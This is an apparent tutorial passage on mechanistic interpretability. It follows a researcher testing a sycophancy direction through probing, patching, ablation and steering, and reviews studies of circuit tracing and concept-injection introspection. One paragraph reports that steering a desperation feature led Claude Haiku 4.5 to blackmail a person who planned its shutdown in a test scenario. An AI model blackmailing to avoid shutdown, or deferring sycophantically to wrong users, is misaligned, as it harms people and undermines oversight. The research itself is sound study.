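Suppose the agreement probe reaches an AUC of 0.84 on the new questions and 0.78 on the conversations with false assumptions. The text-only classifier gets 0.66, the best random direction 0.61 and the shuffled probes about 0.50. The probe also gives low scores when the target agrees with users who are right. The researcher could then say that the target's activations at the chosen layer carry linearly readable information about whether it is about to agree with a wrong user, and that the probe isn't just detecting the user's wording or agreement in general.

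She cannot yet say that this information represents deference. As Joshi and colleagues point out about refusal, an earlier layer may represent something else that affects both the activation and the answer. The obvious candidate here is the target's confidence in its own answer. All her questions passed the knowledge filter, but the target may still be more confident in some answers than others, and it may defer mainly when it is less confident. She can check this by comparing questions on which the target was equally confident before the user offered a guess. If the probe's AUC on those questions falls to about 0.5, the probe is mostly detecting low confidence.

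The probe also would not show whether the target uses the information, or whether changing it would have the intended effect. In Buchan's study, agreement was readable at layer 24, but steering there did almost nothing. Steering against agreement at layer 8 reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, even though the activations for the two kinds of agreement were largely distinct. His direction was the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, and changed one with little effect on the other, including in Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher's direction is closer to Buchan's, so she should take particular care to measure agreement with users who are right when she intervenes.

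## Testing with patching, ablation and steering in the target model

To find out whether the target uses the information that the probe reads, the researcher has to change the target's activations and see how this affects its answers. Patching is a good first method because it mostly inserts values the target itself has produced.

### Patching one run into another

She takes a question that the target answers correctly when the user offers no guess, such as the capital of Australia. In the *clean* run, the user says "I think it's Sydney" and the target agrees. In the *corrupted* run, she replaces the guess with a neutral remark of the same length, so that token positions match across the two runs, and the target answers "Canberra". By convention, the clean run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, even when that behaviour is a mistake.

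She scores each run by the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

logit difference = logit("Sydney") − logit("Canberra").

Suppose this is 4.0 in the clean run, which makes "Sydney" about 55 times as probable as "Canberra", and −1.0 in the corrupted run. She repeats the corrupted run, but at layer 45 she replaces the residual stream at the last token with the vector stored from the clean run. The logit difference rises to 2.5. The normalised effect is

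(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.70.

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The ratio becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. If their values are 0.3 and 0.1, a random change of 0.1 in the patched run would count as an effect of 0.5. The researcher should therefore average each of the three quantities over many questions, then divide once.

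The patched vector contains everything the target has worked out at that position by layer 45, possibly including the word "Sydney". To test her direction v, she replaces only the part of the activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h + ((h_other − h)·v / ‖v‖²) v.

With the earlier toy direction (2, 0), an activation of (4, 5) and a stored activation of (1, 3), the result is (1, 5), so only the first entry changes.

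*Denoising* patches clean values into the corrupted run to test whether they are enough to produce the behaviour. *Noising* patches corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the values they replace. Suppose denoising along the agreement direction raises the logit difference from −1.0 to −0.75, which is 5% of the gap between the two runs, whereas noising lowers it from 4.0 to 1.0, which is 60%. Both results fit her hypothesis that the direction represents deference, which should have little effect in the corrupted run, where the user has offered no guess, and a larger effect in the clean run, where the user has offered one. If she had tried only denoising, she might have rejected a correct hypothesis.

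### Metrics and ceilings

The size of an effect depends on how the researcher measures it. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Sydney" would be 27% in the corrupted run, 92% in the patched run and 98% in the clean run. Measured by these probabilities, the same patch would have a normalised effect of 0.92. If she counted only which answer was more likely, the effect would be 1. Logit differences are useful for finding where something happens, because the contributions of different components roughly add up. Her registered claim is about how often the target agrees, so whether it passes should depend on agreement rates.

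A patching score also has a ceiling. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a simple copying task. The model reads five words, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words. It then sees the first five words again and should produce the target. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last position of one example into another and counted how often the model produced the first example's target. At the best layer, the score was at least 0.96 in the four larger models but only 0.47 in the smallest.

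The smallest model, Pythia-70M, gets this task right only about 49% of the time without patching, so its patching score of 0.47 was about as high as it could be. In the three smallest models, the score had to match the model's accuracy because the best layer to patch was the last one. After that layer, the output depends only on the vector that the researchers replaced, so the patched run had to repeat the first example's answer, right or wrong. In the two largest models, the best layer was two layers before the end, which makes their scores more informative.

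The researcher should report the target model's unpatched performance beside every patching score. She should also be wary of high scores from very late layers, where patching the whole vector mostly copies a finished answer from one run to the other.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Ablation needs a replacement value, and zero is not always a neutral choice. In the toy example, activations averaged (3, 1) on prompts the model refused and (1, 1) on those it accepted. Setting the component along the refusal direction to zero turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), which is further from the refused average than the accepted average is. Setting it to its overall average instead gives (2, 1), halfway between the two groups. Either change might stop refusal, but zeroing might also make the model behave oddly because later layers have rarely received such an input.

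Bayat Makou and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement activations can matter. They used an automated search to find the connections between components that each model needed for copying, and repeated it for words of different frequencies. Some connections appeared for only one frequency group. To test whether these connections were specialised, the researchers added them to a core shared by all groups and measured the gain in accuracy. They replaced the activations on every connection outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, zeros or average values.

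| Model | Replacement | Gain on the same frequency group | Gain on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Corrupted prompt | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-160M | Zeros | 12.7 points | 12.7 points |
| Pythia-160M | Averages | 40.1 points | 38.6 points |
| Pythia-410M | Corrupted prompt | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-410M | Zeros | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | Averages | 36.1 points | 29.3 points |

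The added connections in Pythia-410M appear to contribute nothing under zero ablation, but they contribute 29 to 45 points under the other two methods. Zero ablation probably damaged the model so badly that no small set of connections could restore its performance.

When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, the gain was slightly larger on the same frequency group in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat this as a by-product of the replacement method, because the difference was not significant with zeros or averages. The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest. Using zeros left little to measure in the larger models, and using averages raised the advantage in Pythia-410M from 1.6 to 6.8 points, though with more noise. There is better support for their broader conclusion that connections which looked specialised helped almost as much on other words.

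The researcher used the subtraction formula in her proxy, so she should use it for the registered test in the target. She should also report the result she gets with average values. If the two results disagree, she should check whether subtraction has also lowered the target's accuracy on ordinary questions.

Whole circuits are also hard to compare between the proxy and target, because they can look different even when nothing important differs between the models. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the circuit search three times for each frequency group, with fresh examples each time. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit did about as well on the others' test examples as on its own.

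A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the shared core was 85 percentage points more accurate when the researchers preserved all of its components' outputs than when they preserved only the connections the search had selected. Researchers who claim that a small circuit is sufficient in the target model should specify which of these they preserved.

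### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can have a small effect even if the model normally relies on it. Suppose an attention head adds 3.0 to the logit difference, and a few later heads together add 0.5. When the researcher ablates the first head, the later heads' combined contribution rises to 2.5, so the logit difference falls by only 1.0. The first head's *direct effect* is 3.0, but the *total effect* of removing it is 1.0.

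She can detect this by recording what later components contribute before and after the ablation. If their contributions rise, they are compensating.

Later layers may also write a direction back into the residual stream after she removes it. If ablation at the planned layer has little effect, she can remove the direction at that layer and every later one, but she should report this as exploratory because her plan specifies only one layer. This would still miss compensation along a different direction.

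### Small-model methods in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied methods from small-model research to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, where it must give the letter of the right option. Much of the earlier work had used tiny models or a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

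| Chinchilla model | Accuracy when it must give the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion parameters | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion parameters | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to encode some of the answers but fail to turn them into letters. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that required no knowledge, such as which option matches a word fragment. Only the largest model beat chance on these. They suspect the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard.

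To find the components responsible, they measured each one's direct effect on the final logits, which are, apart from a shared rescaling, the sum of what every attention head and MLP layer contributes. One run of the model therefore gives the direct effect of every component, which saves a great deal of computing power when there are 80 layers with 64 heads each. Of about 5,200 components, 45 (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

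The researchers then patched each of the 45 components from one question into another with a different correct letter. The total effects matched the direct ones only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggested that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong. Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect because it collects the content of the correct answer and passes it on to other heads. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance.

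The "correct letter" heads, the most interesting group, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and raise the logit of that letter. Lieberum and colleagues reduced these heads' queries at the final position and keys at the labels to three dimensions and found no loss of performance on ordinary questions. Three dimensions can always hold the differences among four averages, and the experiment showed that the heads needed little else to tell the labels apart.

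They guessed that the three dimensions represented "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should also work with other labels and formats:

| Change to the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little change |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | Compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of A, B, C and D | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

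With random letters, the keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were closer to their averages, so they separated the options less clearly. The heads seem to use both something general about position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. The result with numbers is harder to interpret because the model could not do the task with them, so this was not a fair test of how it does the task. The result does show that the explanation would poorly predict the heads' behaviour on unusual questions.

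The methods scaled well, in that they found a small set of important components in a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2, but the explanation of what those components represent held only partly. Neither result shows that an explanation from a small model is true of a large one, because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task, so there was no small-model explanation to test.

The researcher needs to separate these claims in her own results. If her procedure finds a direction in the target that changes agreement, the procedure has worked and her main claim may pass. Her interpretation of the direction as deference is a further claim, and testing it requires the equivalent of changing the labels. She could attribute the same wrong guess to the user, a textbook or a stranger, and predict before the test which of these cases the ablation should affect.

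### Circuit tracing from an 18-layer model to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Two Anthropic papers from 2025 come closer to testing whether an explanation carries over. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method on a small 18-layer transformer, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, they replaced the MLP layers with these features, added back the part of the MLP outputs that the features did not reproduce, and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a later feature, it contributes 0.6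 to that feature's input.

The result is a graph of features and connections that runs from the prompt to the answer. It can be enormous, so the researchers removed the least influential features. This typically made the graph ten times smaller and lost about 20% of the behaviour it explained. They then tested the smaller graph's explanation by changing features in the original model.

The substitute was less accurate for Haiku, although it had three times as many features:

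| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features active on an average token | 88 | 235 |

Even in the 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time when it ran without corrections. The test used prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

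Addition lets us compare the two models directly. Given "36+59=", Haiku works along several paths at once. One handles the final digits, with features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promote answers ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, with features for totals around 92. Together these give 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column but kept the right tens digit. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91, though adding 6 to 6 in the same way would have given 92. The researchers therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

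Ameisen and colleagues report the same structure in the 18-layer model and in Haiku, with clearer patterns in Haiku. The smaller model did much better when the prompt began with "calc:", which Haiku did not need. The shared structure is good evidence that an explanation found in a small research model can also hold in a commercial one, at least for simple arithmetic. However, they re-derived the explanation in Haiku using a newly trained transcoder, and they compared the two structures by inspection instead of testing a registered prediction.

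Some of the similarity may also come from the method. A feature responds to a sum of its inputs, so it cannot detect "the total is 5" in one step without also responding to some pairs of numbers with a different total. Ameisen and colleagues note that intermediate features, such as the one for 6 plus 9, arise partly from how the model and the transcoder are built. Two models studied with the same method might therefore both show such features even if they differed in other ways.

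### How well the traced circuits predict interventions

To test the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned to each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph had ordered the effects perfectly. The graphs are useful for choosing what to test, but 0.72 is not the fraction of their claims that are true.

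They also made the same change in the substitute and in the original, then compared the downstream effects. One layer after the change in the 18-layer model, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8. The errors grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions.

The case studies did better than one might expect from these figures, partly because the tests were easier. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on the next is almost certain to appear, because the graph and the experiment use the same connection. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether effects further along the chain also appear. They usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which also made success more likely.

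In the companion paper on Haiku, the researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so a graph for a new behaviour is unlikely to be as good.

One failure of circuit tracing involves multiple-choice questions. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that a feature for text following "(B)" led to the answer "B", but not how Haiku had picked that option. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found that this step depended on where the correct-letter heads attended. Circuit tracing takes attention patterns as given, so it leaves out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features in Haiku that respond to the correct option and used interventions to confirm that they were important, but this took manual work.

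The agreement behaviour could easily have the same problem. The target may agree because heads near the end of the prompt attend to the user's guess. If the company gives the researcher a graph traced with attention fixed, it might show "Sydney" leading to "Sydney" but nothing about deference. When she ablates or steers in the target, she should let attention change in response.

### Steering the target

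Companies already use steering when they assess models for release, but a steering result from only one setting is easy to misread. The researcher needs to choose a layer and a strength, and to check that any change comes from the steering direction and not from a general disruption of the model.

The length of a direction is arbitrary, so she should first scale it to length 1. She can then express the steering strength as a share of the typical activation length at each layer. If activations at layer 45 have a typical length of 100, a strength of 10% means adding a vector of length 10. Activations usually grow through the network, so adding the same vector at a later layer would be a weaker intervention.

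Trying all 38 layers in her range at eight strengths on 1,000 questions would require 304,000 answers. She can search more coarsely, with every third layer, the same eight strengths and 200 of her first 1,000 questions. That takes 20,800 answers. She then fixes the layer and strength and tests them on the new questions. These are invented results for one layer:

| Strength | Agrees with wrong users | Agrees with right users | Correct on ordinary questions | Garbled answers |
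|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 9% | 93% | 85% | 0% |
| −10% | 13% | 95% | 87% | 0% |
| 0 | 20% | 97% | 88% | 0% |
| +10% | 34% | 98% | 87% | 0% |
| +20% | 52% | 98% | 84% | 1% |
| +40% | 41% | 70% | 52% | 30% |

As steering strength increases from −20% to +20%, agreement with wrong users rises steadily and little else changes. At +40%, agreement falls because the target model is breaking down, and nearly a third of its answers are garbled. A researcher who had tried only +40% would have seen agreement double from 20% to 41% and might have reported a success.

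Testing the effects of both adding and subtracting the direction helps to rule out general disruption. If both raise agreement with the user, the steering may be disrupting the target model and making it repeat the user's words. The effect can still be real if only one of them changes agreement, because a model that rarely agrees with users who are wrong has little room to agree less.

Her plan includes 20 random directions as a control, which she should scale to the same length as the agreement direction and add at the same layer. If her direction were no better than the random ones, it would have the largest effect of all 21 only about 5% of the time. As with the probe, she should build the random directions from differences between activations at random positions, because purely random vectors may be too easy to beat. She can also compare her direction with one derived from the shuffled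 labels in her probe controls.

To measure fluency, she can compute the probability that the unsteered target assigns to the steered answers. Repetitive text can score well because a phrase becomes easier to predict after it has appeared several times, so she should also count repeated phrases. She already plans to measure accuracy on ordinary questions and agreement with users who are right. She should also measure how often the target refuses harmless requests and how long its answers are.

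Before looking at the results, she should decide how large a side effect she will accept. If she allows ordinary accuracy to change by at most five percentage points, she could use any strength in the table up to 20%. Without such a limit, she would be tempted to choose the strength that changed agreement the most.

The chosen features can be important even if the model responds weakly when they are changed. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the answer changed, and to add inactive features at well above their usual levels. They suspect that the features they changed captured only part of the mechanism. Strong interventions cause more general damage, so they make the controls more important.

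### Why a real feature may fail to steer

A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that looked almost the same but had different effects. Both responded to the word "green", promoted words for green and were active when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

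The two features affected different later features. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other was connected to features for the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. They had missed this effect at first because they tested the feature on a question where it did not matter.

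To find a feature's later connections, they used a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced. Multiplying what one feature writes by what another reads gives a weight V between them. With millions of features, many pairs have large weights but are never active on the same text, so those weights make no difference in practice. The measure corrects for this:

corrected weight from i to j = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j],

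where a_i and a_j are the two features' activations and E is the average over a large body of text. If the features are never active together, the corrected weight is zero. Ameisen and colleagues caution that it handles suppression poorly. A feature whose job is to keep another one switched off will rarely be active alongside it, so the measure can miss the connection.

Anthropic tested whether this information helps predict the effects of steering. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

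| Information given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Text that most activates each feature | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words each feature promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on descriptions of what activates a feature were barely better than guessing. Adding the feature's later connections helped, but the predictions were still poor. With only ten groups, the exact scores are uncertain, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The groups also cannot be used to estimate how often features fail to steer in general, because the researchers chose them so that exactly one feature in each would work.

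They found a similar split among features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, the model learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. It normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one desperation feature led it to blackmail the person, while strengthening the other candidates had no effect. The feature that worked was connected to features for acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to be about discussing it.

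A probe for agreement could have the same problem. It might find a direction that represents agreement as a topic, which would be active when the target processes text about two people agreeing but wouldn't control whether the target itself agrees with a user. The researcher can check this by steering with the direction while the target summarises a dispute, and again while it answers users who are wrong. If steering makes the people in the summary seem more agreeable but doesn't change the target's answers to those users, the direction is real but represents something other than what she claimed.

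## What a failed test means: concept injection in Claude and in open models

Suppose the researcher removes her direction from the 70-billion-parameter model and the model still agrees with wrong users almost as often as before. She can use her plan to decide whether this counts against the claim, but not to find out why the test failed. A dispute about whether language models can report changes to their own activations shows how to find out, because several groups have tested the same claim in different models. The claim was first made about Claude, a closed commercial model, and outsiders then tested it in open models. This is the reverse of the order in the running example, but a test can fail in the same ways in either direction.

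### An injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added concept vectors to the residual stream of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed. To get a vector for bread, he recorded the activation just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the answer. When he injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

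Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and claimed to detect an injected thought before naming the right concept. At the best injection strength and layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model), Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The commercial models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection.

These four scoring rules differ from the four parts of Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness. Under the definition, a model's report about its internal state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, and must not come from reading its own output. It must also draw on an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about bread", and not only on a tendency to say "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not show this last part directly. The 20% rate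 of correct reports therefore does not establish that Claude introspects in the full sense he defined.

He also ran several controls. The same vectors did not make Claude say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Random vectors worked less well, producing reports in 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injection.

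### No successes in 400 trials

An independent replicator tried the experiment in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, and had no successes in 400 trials. The trials covered two concepts (love and all-caps text), five strengths and two prompt formats, with 20 repeats of each combination. All used layer 84 of 126, to match the relative depth that worked best in Claude. Further searches using smaller steps in strength and layers 70, 90 and 100 also found nothing. The replicator tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific to Anthropic's training and is not a general property of large chat models.

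If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the success rate:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials included | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 400 | 0.75% |
| One strength | 80 | 3.7% |
| One strength and one concept | 40 | 7.2% |
| One strength, one concept and one prompt format | 20 | 13.9% |

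The first row is misleading because the five strengths were not equally fair tests. At low strengths, Llama wrote normally but did not mention the concept. Above a strength of about 11, it named the concept but wrote nonsense. Only strengths near 11 could have produced a success, so most trials had little chance of succeeding whatever Llama's abilities. Still, if Llama had matched Opus at a suitable strength, the 20 trials there would probably have included a success, since the chance of 20 failures would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

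The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but 200 trials on the same concept are not. If a model always detects 10 of 50 concepts and never detects the other 40, its overall detection rate is 20%. An experimenter who tests two randomly chosen concepts would still have a 64% chance of picking two that the model never detects, and repeating the trials would not change that.

Real concepts can vary almost this much. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B detected injections of "trees" 97% of the time and injections of "monuments" never. When N trials come in groups of m, they are worth roughly

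N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ measures how alike the trials in a group are, from 0 to 1. In Gemma, the easier half of 500 concepts had a detection rate of about 66% and the harder half about 9%, which implies a ρ of at least 0.35. If Llama is similar, 400 trials on two concepts reveal about as much about concepts in general as one trial on each of six concepts. The replicator did not choose the two at random, since both had worked in Claude, but a concept that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

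### The same model at an earlier layer

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the experiment in the same Llama model with 821 concepts, eight layers and four strengths, or 26,272 trials. Among coherent answers, Llama claimed to detect an injection 32% of the time when the concept was injected at layer 30 and 4% of the time at layer 70. It named the right concept 13% of the time at layer 30 and 0.7% at layer 80. It never falsely claimed to detect an injection in 50 control trials.

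The failed replication was therefore run on the part of the model where the effect is weakest. Suppose its true success rate at layer 84 was the 0.7% that Lederman and Mahowald found at layer 80. If only the 80 trials at strength 10 were informative, the chance of seeing no successes was 0.993⁸⁰, or 57%. Counting only those 80 trials is a guess. Lederman and Mahowald found that strengths from 7 to 10 were usable and that the model lost almost all coherence at 11, but the two experiments may have scaled their vectors differently. Lederman and Mahowald's grader was also more lenient, accepting answers such as "weather" for "lightning", which probably explains some of the difference in results.

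Layer 84 was a reasonable first choice. But layer 30 is only about a quarter of the way through Llama, while the best layer in Gemma 3 27B was layer 37 of 62, or 60% of the way through. Relative depth is not a reliable way to choose a layer here, as it wasn't for attention heads.

Two technical differences could also have contributed. The replicator reduced the precision of Llama's weights to 8 bits each to fit the model on rented hardware, and this *quantisation* could have disturbed a weak signal. The replicator's injection code may also differ from Anthropic's, although a gross error in it is unlikely because strong injections did make Llama name the concept. Someone could test the effect of precision by injecting the same vectors at layer 30 in an 8-bit and a full-precision copy of the model.

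A different design could have made better use of 400 trials. Testing 12 concepts once each at eight layers and four strengths takes 384 trials, 48 of them at layer 30. Even at half of Lederman and Mahowald's success rate, and assuming mostly coherent answers, there would be a 96% chance of at least one success in those 48 trials. The experimenter could then run a larger test at that setting with new concepts.

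### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald's success also changed what the original result seemed to mean. They argue that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, but 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it.

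Several further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald placed the concept word earlier in the conversation, naming improved more than detection. When they stopped injecting before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept less often for injections at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. These results fit an explanation in which the model first detects a disturbance, then names the right concept because the vector still makes that word more likely.

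Their controls make even the detection result less certain. They injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At the layers where it did distinguish the two, at one setting it still claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands.

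They first took the gap in detection rates between questions about Qwen and questions about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this when longer questions about Qwen also gave low detection rates at the same early layers. The question about the other model had been much longer than the original, so the comparison had changed both the question's length and its subject. The researcher should check her own comparisons for this kind of mismatch before deciding that a result in the target model contradicts her result in the proxy.

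### Different measures, different answers

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and removed the vector before asking the model about the injection, so any effect on the answer had to come from stored activations. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

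With the plain prompt, a researcher who sampled 400 answers would expect about one "yes" and could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted activations from the middle of the model into next-token probabilities. The signal for "yes" was strongest around layer 60 of 64, then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Some information about the injection was present but barely affected the answer.

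A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Even in Qwen, the most accurate of 24 prompts, at 84%, was a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. The document may therefore not help by teaching the model anything about introspection.

The results for Qwen2.5-72B disagree more sharply. It reached 89% accuracy in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that it almost never reported an injection. The two tests used different prompts, injection methods and measures, so the results do not show which difference caused the disagreement.

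Singh and colleagues also questioned what passing the test shows. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced the basic pattern found in Claude, but when they had to choose between a prompt manipulation, an activation injection and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither". They conclude that success in the original test could reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

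Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, do not see this as an alternative to introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change, arises inside the model and is not a direct translation of the change into words. The two groups disagree partly about how to define introspection, and detection rates cannot settle that question.

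Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed one test and partly passed another. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injections made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked about an injected thought, but that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole increase. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by injecting a vector at one of ten labelled tokens and asking which token had changed. The same model chose correctly 44% of the time, averaged over six sets of labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

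This is only a partial success. Zou and colleagues had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in separate trials. With one set of labels, the model correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

### Detection or lost confidence

A more sceptical explanation is that an injection makes a model less sure of whatever it was going to say. Let d be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" is

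p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

Suppose an injection shrinks every d to a quarter of its value. These are invented figures for two questions:

| Question | d before | "Yes" before | d after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | 0.2% | −1.5 | 18% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −20 | About 0% | −5 | 0.7% |

The injection has only reduced the model's confidence, but the result looks like detection, with few false claims, a "yes" rate of 18% after an injection and hardly any change on the control question. Lindsey's control compared how often Claude said "yes", so it could have missed a shift like the one in the second row. If such a shift led Claude to say "yes", the active vector could then have supplied the right concept.

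An analysis of 14 open models from five families measured d directly. On average, injections moved d about as far on factual questions as on the detection question, but individual models differed widely. Strong initial preferences for "yes" or "no" generally moved towards zero. When the detection question named a concept, no model showed a significantly larger shift for the injected concept than for an unrelated one.

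Lost confidence probably explains some of the apparent successes in yes-or-no tests, but it cannot explain all the open-model results. Injecting "trees" in Gemma turned a firm "no" into a reliable "yes", whereas lost confidence can only bring d closer to zero. Nor does it explain how Zou and colleagues' models found the right position among ten, or how Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could identify most of nine concepts after the vector was gone. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections tended to favour "no" inside Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B on control questions. These findings do not show whether lost confidence explains the results in Claude.

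### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, using transcoders to divide its MLP layers into features. They found *gate* features that promote "no" by default and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates some of a very large number of other features, called *evidence carriers*, which suppress the gates so Gemma can report the injection.

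To test this, they injected concepts but reset the gates to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary run, Gemma's output reported an injection in up to 25% of trials. The gates therefore influence detection but are not the whole mechanism.

The mechanism appears to develop after pretraining. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. It first distinguished injections from control trials after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma, removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false claims from 0% to 7.3%. Chat training could therefore both create the ability and make a model less likely to show it, which would help explain why models of similar size get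 such different results.

Zou and colleagues describe a different mechanism in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They found groups of 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two later heads that help select its position. Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered in Gemma 3 27B. Both results could be correct, because the tasks differed and a group of heads can matter even if no single head does. But a researcher who had read only one study might search for the wrong kind of component in Claude.

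### A checklist for a failed test

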